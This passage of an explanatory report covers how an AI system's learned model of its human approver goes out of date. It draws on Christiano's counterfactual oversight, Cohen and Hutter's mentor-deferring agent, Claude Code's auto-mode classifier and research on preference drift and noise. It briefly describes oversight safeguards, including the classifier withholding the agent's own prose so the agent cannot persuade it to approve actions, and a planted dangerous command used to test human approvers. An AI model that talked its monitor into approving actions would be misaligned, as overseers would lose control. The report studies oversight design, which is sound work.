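# Keeping an AI system's model of its human overseer up to date

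## What is a model of an overseer, and how does it fall out of date?

An AI system that acts on people's behalf often needs approval before it acts. The person or group who must give that approval is its *overseer*. The system can ask the overseer, or it can predict what the overseer would answer and act on the prediction. The learned predictor it uses for this is an *overseer model*. The model learns from the overseer's past answers, so it describes the overseer as they were when they gave those answers. People change their minds, take on other duties and leave their jobs, but the model's predictions stay the same unless it is given information about these changes.

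The rest of this report uses one invented example. A company's purchasing agent makes 1,000 decisions a day by predicting which orders the finance manager would approve. When its model of the manager is new, 5% of its predictions, or 50 a day, are wrong, meaning that the manager would have given the opposite answer. Later, 15% are wrong, or 150 a day. The agent's output may not reveal the extra 100, because a wrong prediction looks just like a right one. The direct way to find them is to collect *fresh answers*, which are new judgments made by the manager, and compare them with the model's predictions. The share that differ is the *disagreement rate*. A model is *stale* when its error has risen above an agreed limit because the overseer's judgments have changed or a different person has become the overseer.

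### Why a system would predict approval

Asking takes time. If the finance manager spent one minute on each of 1,000 requests a day, she would need almost 17 hours a day, and the agent would sit idle while it waited. The summary of a research grant on this subject, included in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), warns that as AI becomes more capable, human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive".

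A second problem is that people who have to approve everything stop reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't prove inattention. The same users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval.

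Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address the same problem in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. An agent may need many pieces of personal data to complete one request, and asking permission for each would defeat the purpose of having an agent. So they built overseer models of individual people. They asked 205 participants which personal data they would let an AI assistant pass to which tools, in areas such as finance, health and travel. Their predictor combines a language model, prompted with the person's earlier decisions, with collaborative filtering, a recommender-system technique that uses data from people with similar histories. Over all requests, it matched the person's real decision 85.1% of the time. When Wu and colleagues kept only high-confidence predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those covered only about 26% of requests.

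Wu and colleagues reached an error of about 5% on the most confident quarter of their predictions and about 15% overall. If the purchasing agent used an equally strict threshold with the same coverage, it would send about 740 orders a day back to the finance manager.

The study also shows how much a person's past decisions improve the model's predictions. Given only demographics and stated attitudes, the model was right 66.9% of the time. A rule that always answered yes would have done slightly better, at 69%, because participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data. With the decisions from one to four past queries, the model's accuracy rose to 77.7%. Wu and colleagues divided each person's answers by question and not by date, so these results show how accurate such a model is when it is new, not how its accuracy changes as it ages.

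### The human in the counterfactual loop

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* holds the fullest text of a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, for getting the benefit of a person's judgment at a tiny fraction of the cost. People commonly distinguish three kinds of supervision. A system may run with full autonomy; it may have a human *in* the loop, who tells it what to do; or it may have a human *on* the loop, who watches and can override it. Christiano adds a human in the *counterfactual* loop, which works like this:

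1. The system reaches a point where it needs the overseer's judgment on an action.
2. It flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example heads has a probability of 0.001%, or one flip in 100,000.
3. On heads, the system puts the case and its context to the person, who may reply long after the decision. On tails, it consults nobody.
4. Either way, the system predicts the answer that the person would eventually give if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction.

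Even when the coin lands heads, the system acts on the prediction. The person's real answer may arrive too late to govern the action, but it gives the predictor a concrete fact to be right or wrong about. For this to work, the predictor must have no way to foresee how the coin will land. Then "what would the person have said?" becomes an ordinary conditional question (given heads, what will the person say?), and past consultations are direct evidence about it.

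The coin also provides a way to estimate the system's error rate, though Christiano doesn't mention this. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on what the case is about, the consulted cases are a random sample of all cases, and the disagreement rate on them is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on the rest. A system that consulted the person only when it was unsure would not get an unbiased estimate. The estimate improves with more answers, but at 1,000 decisions a day, a coin with a 0.001% chance of heads comes up heads only about once every hundred days.

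In exchange, the person gets more time. One overseer can supervise many machines and can spend an hour on a judgment that a machine needed in a second. The overseer could also be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, a democracy.

Christiano gives two reasons for never letting the probability of consulting the person reach zero, even once the predictor is good. The first is to keep the person in practice, since someone who steps in very rarely may forget what the job is. He considers this a very weak requirement because it applies to the person and not to each machine, so a few reviews a day, or even a month, across a warehouse of thousands of machines would meet it. The second is that consultations provide training data. A weak system may need them regularly to predict anything, but a sophisticated one needs few because it can draw on other evidence. For example, from "Please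 be careful with those boxes" it can infer that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

A third reason to keep collecting fresh answers, and arguably the best, is *drift*, a change over time in the overseer's judgments on the same kinds of case. The need for training data shrinks as the predictor improves, but the need to check for change doesn't, because even ten thousand answers from last year are no evidence about a decision the manager came to last week. The *audit rate*, the share of decisions on which somebody collects a fresh answer, therefore has to stay above zero however much past data there is.

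Christiano does allow for changes in the overseer's environment. He counts it as an advantage that the predicted response can follow such changes, provided that the predictor knows about them and can work out how the person would react. This doesn't cover changes in the person. Elsewhere he writes that a system with a weak predictor may make mistakes a human would catch, but "it won't fail by virtue of having different preferences than a human overseer". This is true only while the overseer's preferences stay the same, because a stale model's predictions reflect preferences that the overseer has since given up.

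### A mentor consulted less and less

Christiano's coin keeps the same bias for ever. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove theorems about an agent that consults a *mentor*, perhaps a human, less often as it learns. The agent is an idealised Bayesian reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. The mentor can choose an action in the agent's place whenever the agent defers.

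The agent keeps two countable sets of hypotheses. The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains world-models, each describing a way the environment might respond to actions. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains mentor-models, each a *policy*, which is a rule that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action the mentor might choose. The agent updates its probabilities over both sets as evidence comes in. When it acts for itself, it is pessimistic: it takes enough of the most probable world-models to cover a fraction $\beta$ of its total probability (say, 95%), then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models.

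At each step $t$ the agent decides whether to defer:

- It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates $X_t$, the reward to expect if that mentor acted in that world.
- It calculates $Y_t$, the worst-case reward to expect if it acts for itself.
- It draws a positive random number $Z_t$, and defers to the mentor if $X_t > Y_t + Z_t$. It also defers if $Y_t = 0$.

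In words, the agent defers when the mentor might plausibly do a good deal better. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of deferring at step $t$. The exact result about consultation is Corollary 7: with probability 1,

$$\theta_t \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Corollary 6 supplies the reassurance. With probability 1, the long-run value of the agent's own policy $\pi^\beta$ in the true environment $\mu$ is at least that of the mentor's policy $\pi^m$:

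$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\; \left[ V_\mu^{\pi^\beta}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\pi^m}(h_{<t}) \right] \ge 0,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history up to step $t$ and $V$ is expected discounted reward. So the agent ends up hardly ever consulting the mentor, and does at least as well as if the mentor had made every choice.

Both results rest on an assumption that Cohen and Hutter state just before them: $\mu \in \mathcal{M}$ and $\pi^m \in \mathcal{P}$. The true mentor is a single policy, $\pi^m$, with no time index, and it was among the agent's hypotheses from the start. The update rule treats the mentor in the same way. The probability of a mentor-model $\pi$ is

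$$w'(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w'(\pi) \prod_{k<t,\; q_k=1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}),$$

where $w'(\pi)$ is its prior probability, $a_k$ is the action at step $k$, and $q_k = 1$ marks the steps at which the agent deferred. An answer from the first day counts as fully as one from yesterday, because both are supposed to come from the same rule.

A mentor can follow one fixed rule and still change her behaviour, because a policy here may depend on the entire recorded history. The theorems therefore apply to a mentor who turns stricter after every fraud in the record. They don't apply when the rule itself changes, for example when a mentor comes back from holiday with different views about suppliers, or when a different mentor takes over. Formally, we can treat "the old rule until step 400,000, the new rule after that" as a single long rule and suppose that $\mathcal{P}$ contained it all along.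 The theorems then apply again, but they help very little in practice because they describe behaviour in the limit. Cohen and Hutter say they would have liked finite bounds but have only asymptotic results, so there is no figure for how many steps the agent would go on following the old rule.

Meanwhile, the agent learns less about the mentor as $\theta_t$ falls, because the product in the update rule includes only steps at which the agent deferred. This does no harm if the mentor doesn't change, but if she does, the agent is least likely to consult her when it has had the longest run of success with her old views.

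The paper's main safety result has a similar gap. According to Theorem 11, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, never cause a given kind of event unless an action chosen by the mentor has already caused it. (The theorem holds for events that a program can recognise within set limits of time and memory.) This is valuable against new disasters. But if the mentor ordered from a supplier for two years and has now turned against it, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent won't order from it again, because the mentor has already done so.

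This agent pursues reward, and approval affects it only through the mentor's example. Cohen and Hutter give a toy case in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads gives twice the reward, and they prove that their agent picks heads more than half the time. A purchasing agent that must do what the finance manager would approve has less freedom than that, so it has more to lose from an inaccurate model of her.

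### Auto mode: a deployed substitute for approval

Claude Code's auto mode is the closest thing in wide use to a model of an overseer. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans in August 2026. Until then, Claude Code asked the user before most commands and file edits. In auto mode, a separate AI model called the classifier reviews actions "as a substitute for a human approver" (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

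The user's own allow and deny rules settle many cases without the classifier, and Claude Code also lets through read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory. For the rest, according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. Claude Code strips out tool results so that hostile text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action.

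The review starts with a fast filter that outputs a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. The classifier reviews the same material a second time, with written reasoning, only if the filter flags the action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, Anthropic found that the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together would have blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

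When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides whether to approve the action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total carries on through the session until it triggers a pause. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. If the session has no way to prompt a user, the action doesn't run and Claude continues with its other work.

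Auto mode's classifier works from instructions that are mostly the same for every user, so it is not a model of one person. The shared template has slots for the infrastructure a user trusts, the kinds of action to block, and the exceptions. The classifier judges whether the user's words in the session authorize the action. "Clean up my branches", for instance, doesn't authorize a batch delete, whoever typed it. A faithful model of the typical user would be a much worse safeguard, because it would approve 97% of prompts, as the user does. In Anthropic's tests with paid testers, the classifier stopped far more planted dangerous commands than the people did. The same worry applies to the purchasing agent, since a model trained on a manager's hurried clicks will predict hurried clicks.

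This design has no profile of the user that could go out of date. But anything people wrote down and left in place still can, such as allow rules, lists of trusted services and the CLAUDE.md file.

The fallback would be a poor way to detect a stale overseer model, because it triggers when the classifier blocks too much. If the finance manager has become stricter but the purchasing agent's model still predicts that she would approve, there are no blocks to count, and the agent keeps placing orders she would refuse.

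### Four causes of staleness

It helps to write the model's error as a sum. Sort the decisions into kinds, let $p(x)$ be the share of decisions that are of kind $x$, and let $e(x)$ be the probability that the prediction differs from the overseer's real answer on that kind. Then

$$\text{error} = \sum_x p(x)\, e(x).$$

The purchasing agent's error can rise from 5% to 15% because the shares change or because the overseer's answers change. The overseer's answers can change in three ways.

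**The cases change.** Suppose that 90% of orders are for office goods, where the model errs 3% of the time, and 10% are for software subscriptions, where it errs 23% of the time. Its overall error rate is 5%. The company then moves its work online, and software grows to 60% of orders. The overall error rate rises to 15%, though the manager would answer every question as before. The model was always this inaccurate on software, so strictly speaking this isn't drift, but it belongs in the list because the disagreement rate rises just as it would if she had changed her mind.

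**The person's views change.** The manager reads about working conditions at a large supplier and decides to stop buying from it, though no rule has changed and nobody has told her to. If the supplier accounts for one order in nine, and the model used to be wrong on 5% of all orders, including those from this supplier, a complete reversal makes it wrong on 95% of the supplier's orders. That change by itself raises the model's overall error rate to 15%.

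**The person's circumstances or role change.** In October the board freezes discretionary spending until January. The manager still thinks the new desks are good value, but she now refuses them. Christiano's proviso matters here because a capable predictor could probably work out most of her new answers without asking her, but only if it knew about the freeze as well as her past answers. A promotion can also change her answers if it makes her responsible for a wider budget.

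**The person is replaced.** The manager leaves, and a *successor* takes over her role. The old model may still be right about the manager 95% of the time, but her approval no longer counts. The relevant error is now the model's error about the successor, whose views may be close to the manager's or far from them.

These causes can coincide. A successor may arrive in the same month as a spending freeze, and the agent can't tell from the disagreement rate alone how much of the rise is due to each. But they leave different traces. The agent can see a new mix of orders in its own log, without asking anyone. Freezes and handovers usually come with a memo and a date. A change of view tends to come with neither, and the manager herself may not be able to say when it happened.

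## How much do people's judgments change over weeks and years?

People usually don't announce that their views have changed, so whoever runs the purchasing agent has to assume how often the finance manager's views change. An annual check is enough if they change once in ten years, but if they change every few weeks, a model trained in January may be out of date by March. Researchers have measured change over periods from two weeks to several decades, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI. Their results range from almost no change to more than half of people changing, and much of that range comes from differences in what the studies counted as a change.

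### Everyday preferences over thirteen weeks

The most detailed recent data come from Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, a test of whether AI assistants keep up with users whose preferences change. To make their simulated users realistic, they needed to know how often events change what real people like, so they surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from food and crowds to risk and competition, on a seven-point scale. Including the event-related ratings described next, the dataset has 83,024 ratings.

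At every survey, participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated them. Two weeks later they reported whether the event had happened and rated the six again. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that had happened or were under way, 17.5% met this test (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved did so by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. The share of events that count depends heavily on the threshold, from 69.6% at one point to 6.6% at four.

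Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of this calculation and didn't compare them with events that took place. So 17.5% is the rate of large change *after* an event, and we can't tell how much of that change the event caused. People also sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, which is called *response instability*. If each of the six ratings independently had a 13% chance of moving three points or more in two weeks for no reason, about 17.5% of events would pass the test by chance alone. The true chance may be much lower, since three points is a large move on this scale, but nobody knows without a comparison group. The released data record which events were delayed or cancelled, so anyone could make the comparison.

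If much of the movement is noise, 17.5% overstates how fast a model goes out of date. Participants also chose the preferences they expected the event to affect, so their other preferences probably moved less. If we take the 17.5% at face value, one new event a fortnight would bring a cluster of large changes about every eleven weeks. That is a reasonable pessimistic assumption for the finance manager, but not an estimate of her actual rate.

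The participants aren't much like her either. All but one gave an age between 18 and 39. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, found more lasting change among Americans aged 18 to 30 than among older ones, according to a later paper they co-wrote. Of the 160 participants, 139 worked in data annotation or AI training, which seems close to what real overseers do, but they rated their own tastes and habits rather than an AI system's actions.

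Participants in the study also predicted their own later ratings, up to twelve weeks ahead. If people do this well, the manager could warn the agent about coming changes. Li and colleagues offer the forecasts as data for testing *projection bias*, the tendency to overestimate how much one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. They present no result on projection bias, and they don't use the forecasts to calculate the 17.5%. If the bias is real, the manager's forecast would understate how much she will change.

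### Asking people whether they have changed

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an overseer's situation, because it concerned how an AI system should behave. In 2023, 1,500 people had written a few sentences of instructions for an imaginary AI model. About 22 months later, the researchers showed 530 of them their old text and asked whether it still represented their preferences, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed. They then invited all 530 to edit the text until it represented their preferences, and 46.8% changed something, so at least 206 people both endorsed their old answer and edited it.

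The 92% is probably too high as a measure of stability, since people easily agree with a text they wrote themselves. The 46.8% is too high as a measure of changed minds, because some people only tidied their spelling or phrasing. But other edits softened a rule, replaced it, or added a limit on what the AI should do. So if the finance manager is asked once a year whether her old approvals still reflect her views, a yes doesn't prove that the model is current, and her answers on particular orders are better evidence.

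### Treatment preferences when health changes

Advance care planning in medicine is a close parallel to the overseer model. Patients state which treatments they would want near the end of life, and doctors may later act on that record when the patient can no longer answer. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) points out that the practice assumes these choices stay stable even when the patient's health changes.

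Earlier reviews supported that assumption, but they relied on studies that asked patients only twice, a short time apart. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the 25, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the 15 studies that the reviewers rated as good, the share of patients who changed was 7 percentage points higher for each additional time patients were asked (95% confidence interval 2 to 12 points). The length of the follow-up made no detectable difference.

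Murali and colleagues take this as a sign that preferences are highly dynamic and that infrequent questions miss the changes. But part of the instability could come from how they counted it. They classed a patient as unstable after a single change, so more questions gave more chances to be counted. If patients' wishes never changed, but each repeat question had a 15% chance of getting an answer different from their first, one repeat would class 15% of them as unstable and six repeats would class 62%. The studies in the review asked between two and seven times, so they had one to six repeats. "Over half changed" therefore can't be used as a rate of drift, although it is a good reason not to rely on one old answer.

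The evidence on health is more specific but mixed. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. One study found that poor well-being made patients less likely to change their preferences, while another found that it made them more likely to switch to wanting to die in an institution. Hopelessness was associated with a shift towards preferring quality of life over length of life. Patients who had no clear preference to begin with were the most likely to change where they wanted to die.

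This suggests that the purchasing agent should ask the manager again after a major event, such as a spending freeze, because the event is a weak basis for guessing what she will now say unless it comes with explicit instructions. Her borderline approvals will also probably go out of date before her firm ones do.

Results for a whole population can look much more stable than individual judgments. In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues used answers that a nationally representative sample of older Americans gave in 2012 and 2018. National preferences were stable, as the title says, but the share of people holding a preference can stay the same while many individuals change their minds in opposite directions. The finding is therefore more reassuring for someone modeling the average patient than for the purchasing agent, which has to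 predict one particular manager.

### Attitudes over years and decades

Sociologists have the longest records, from surveys that return to the same people for years. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used them to ask whether people who change an answer tend to change it back. They compared two accounts. In the *settled dispositions* model, person $i$'s answer at time $t$ is

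$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + U_i + \epsilon_{it},$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the average answer, $U_i$ is a fixed personal tendency, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is a temporary deviation that has gone by the next interview. The *active updating* model adds a term $\rho\, y_{i,t-1}$, which carries part of the previous answer forward, so that a change at one interview persists to the next. Three interviews are enough to tell the models apart. If changes last, a person's first answer should resemble the second more than the third. If changes are temporary, it should resemble both equally.

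Vaisey and Kiley applied this to 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a US survey that interviewed three groups of people three times each, about two years apart. That gave 536 datasets. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions showed updating in every group: whether people read a newspaper, whether they kept a gun at home, and whether they went to bars. In the settled model, people do change their answers, but they tend to drift back. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that, by default, we should assume a changed answer isn't permanent.

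Four years may be too short to see slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, therefore analysed 428 measures from six longer-running panels in five countries. He found that people change persistently over their lives, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Answers also fluctuate substantially from year to year. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put the average lasting change Lersch found at about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years.

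Edelmann and colleagues also measured directly how much of the variance in people's answers came from lasting change, using 609 questions from seven panels. They modeled each person's answers as a starting level plus a straight-line trend. Stable differences between people typically made up 55% to 70% of the variance, and lasting personal change 3% to 8%. The remaining 22% to 37% was temporary fluctuation or measurement error.

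The finance manager could still change considerably in ten years. These figures are averages over thousands of people, and the average could be 0.07 even if a few of them changed a great deal. The amount of change also depends on the subject. Edelmann and colleagues found the least lasting change in religious identity, views on gender roles and support for civil liberties, and the most in questions about things that themselves change, such as confidence in particular leaders or a person's current finances. The manager's view of a particular supplier is surely closer to the second group. Her general attitude to risk or fairness may be more durable. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that over three years people kept their positions relative to one another on such values almost as consistently as they do on personality traits.

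### Gradual, sudden and reversing change

How quickly a person's judgment changes, and whether it changes back, affects how much damage is done before anyone notices. Suppose the purchasing agent's error rate goes from 5% to 15% and nobody checks for 100 working days. If the rate rises steadily, the agent makes about 5,000 extra wrong decisions. If the manager changes her mind on the first day, it makes 10,000. If she changes her mind on the first day and changes it back after ten days, it makes 1,000, but a company that had rebuilt the model around her temporary view would then have a model that was out of date again.

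The evidence best supports the view that most changes in judgment later reverse. Vaisey and Kiley's comparison supports this directly, and the large share of fluctuation that Lersch and Edelmann and colleagues found is consistent with it. Some of that fluctuation is survey error, though, so a shift that disappears by the next interview may not have been a real change of mind. Attitudes also change gradually and lastingly, but most do so slowly enough that a check every few months would catch the change in time.

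The evidence is weakest on sudden change, which would cause the most trouble for the purchasing agent. Interviews two years apart can't show whether a view changed overnight or over eighteen months, and a statistical model that assumes a straight-line trend will count part of a sudden jump as fluctuation. Vaisey and Kiley find signs that major public events, such as elections or a financial crisis, can leave lasting changes, but they think such events are rare. Even a large shock may not change people's general values. *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement* (2021) followed 237 Americans to test the prediction that the threat would increase their endorsement of certain moral principles, and found no such effect.

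HorizonBench's ratings, taken two weeks apart on either side of an event, are well timed to detect sudden change. But the 17.5% figure is based on only those two ratings, so it would count a preference that returned to normal a month later the same as one that stayed changed. Participants kept rating the same preferences in later surveys, so the data could distinguish temporary changes from lasting ones.

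### The missing study of real overseers

No published study appears to have measured how the people who approve an AI system's actions change their decisions on similar cases over months. None of the studies above tracked judges, auditors or other professionals deciding similar cases year after year. The purchasing agent's rise from 5% to 15% is therefore an assumption.

The closest studies only partly answer this question. Kirk and colleagues asked people about AI behaviour, but only twice, and about general principles rather than particular actions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) had people look again at an AI system's answers after the original conversation, but with only eight participants over two weeks. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) had laypeople make repeated decisions about hypothetical kidney allocations over a period of days, and predicts larger changes over longer periods.

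Companies that run approval systems could fill part of this gap. Their logs may already hold months of decisions by the same people, but the cases differ from month to month, so a falling approval rate could mean a stricter manager or worse orders. A better test would give the manager the same set of realistic orders every month, mixed in with her ordinary work so she is less likely to recognise them.

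## How can a change of view be told apart from noise and fatigue?

Suppose the finance manager approves an order for standing desks in January and refuses the same order in April. She may have changed her mind, found the order borderline both times, or clicked through January's batch without reading it. If she changed her mind, the purchasing agent's model of her is out of date. Otherwise, the mismatch comes from noise in the answers used to check the model, and retraining the model on her April answer could make it worse.

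### How often people contradict themselves

*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Vijay Keswani and colleagues, studied this question using decisions about kidney allocation. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents, and chose who should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes, and people could do up to five sessions, about two days apart. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

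Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' places each time to make repeats harder to recognise. For each pair, they then counted how often each person departed from their own most common answer. The average rate ranged from 6% to 20%, and was higher for harder pairs.

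Response instability, measured this way, also limits how accurately any model can predict people's answers. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would still have been wrong about 6% to 20% of the answers people gave. Two randomly chosen answers from the same person to the same question conflict more often, up to twice that rate, because either could be the unusual one. For example, if one of a person's ten answers differs from the rest, 20% of the possible pairs conflict.

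Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether people changed how they decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, had the models predict 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how well two sessions' models agreed:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lower values mean more *model instability*. Stability fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

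Model stability can be low even when a person hasn't changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. In an earlier and smaller kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) simulated someone who followed one fixed rule perfectly. Models trained on different sessions still agreed on only about 89% of comparisons. Agreement was about 80% for real people, and about 73% between models of two different people. So roughly half of the apparent inconsistency would appear even in someone who was perfectly consistent. The decline in stability over time in the larger study is better evidence of change, since small samples affect neighbouring and distant sessions alike.

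Keswani and colleagues then split the 404 people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How their decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they started with more complex rules |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change; they kept weighing many features |
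| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They changed the weight they gave to different features considerably |

With a separate AI model for each person, the prediction error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With one model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but that model was less accurate than the separate models for all four groups.

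The 16-point gap could be mostly noise. The researchers put people in the unstable group partly for contradicting themselves, and no model can predict a random answer. The change in error over time is more informative. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, the error for the least stable group grew with the number of questions since training. This growth was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and narrowly missed significance for the second. Steady noise would add the same error however many questions had passed, so either these people's rules changed or their answers became more careless.

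Choices alone can't distinguish a change of view from noise or fatigue. Even the stable groups' growing reliance on one feature might come from mental fatigue or from people working out what they care about. The data could help separate these explanations, because every repeated pair appeared both within sessions and across them. But Keswani and colleagues reported only pooled results for the two kinds of repeat.

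### Close calls and empty answers

Much of the instability comes from questions that the person finds hard. In the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' two experiments, 52 people answered the same six questions, each a choice between two patients, twice a session for up to ten sessions. They departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on the three questions where almost everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial ones. The unusual answers also took longer (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one question), so haste is unlikely to be the main cause. Answers were least stable where a person's own priorities ranked the two patients almost equally. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may be indifferent, in which case she can choose one patient today and the other tomorrow without breaking any rule she holds.

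So a reversal on an order the finance manager used to find obvious is much stronger evidence of a change than a reversal on a borderline one. Recording how strongly she feels when she answers helps. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response again 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 59% if they had called it slightly better. The difference could be chance with so few comparisons, but it fits the kidney results.

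Sometimes a person's answer doesn't reflect any view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictory ratings in PRISM, the 2023 data collection whose participants Kirk and colleagues later contacted again. One person had rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 the content gave no basis for a preference. Such noise doesn't always average out. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts as less harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13 points out of 100.

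The amount of noise also depends on the task and on what counts as a change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six moral dilemmas twice, about a week apart, on a seven-point scale. About half of the ratings changed, but only 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) were steadier, and their ratings changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average on a five-point scale when they compared the same AI responses again. A company therefore has to measure the noise in its own manager's decisions about its own orders.

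### Why hurried approvals are a bad yardstick

Fatigue can push answers in one direction, usually towards yes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers answered permission prompts from Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

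Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and would have allowed only 6 that testers refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to support making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and some of it may reflect who got as far as 50 prompts. But even the early rate is very low, and people do sometimes get worse partway through a task. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a crowd worker who labelled 200 images, almost perfectly for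 the first 120 or so and then much less accurately. The researchers picked this worker because the decline was especially clear, so the case doesn't show how common such declines are.

If the purchasing agent's operators used hurried approvals to judge its model of the manager, they could easily prefer the worse of two models. Suppose the manager, judging carefully, would refuse 100 of 1,000 orders, but late in a long session she refuses only 5 of those and approves everything else. A perfect model of her careful judgment would disagree with 95 of her answers (9.5%), while a model that approved everything would disagree with only 5 (0.5%). The company therefore shouldn't count her routine clicks as fresh answers, and needs to collect fresh answers separately, in short sessions where she has time to read.

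### Standards that change during grading

People also work out their standards by applying them, so more time doesn't solve everything. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In its study, nine practitioners graded a language model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them, for example, began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades.

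All this happened in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. So if the manager contradicts herself within half an hour, it may not be noise, because she may have settled on a stricter rule after seeing twenty orders. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern, and raises the question of how far people's criteria really change and how far people are reacting to the outputs in front of them. For example, the same expensive chair may look reasonable after ten extravagant orders and wasteful after ten modest ones.

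One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A manager who recognises a repeated order might do the same, and so hide a real change of mind.

### Repeating orders to separate the causes

The company can separate these causes by showing the manager the same orders again, both within a session and months later. Contradictions within a session come mostly from noise, while those between sessions also reflect any change of view. The difference between the two contradiction rates is therefore an estimate of the change.

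A workable version for the finance manager might go like this:

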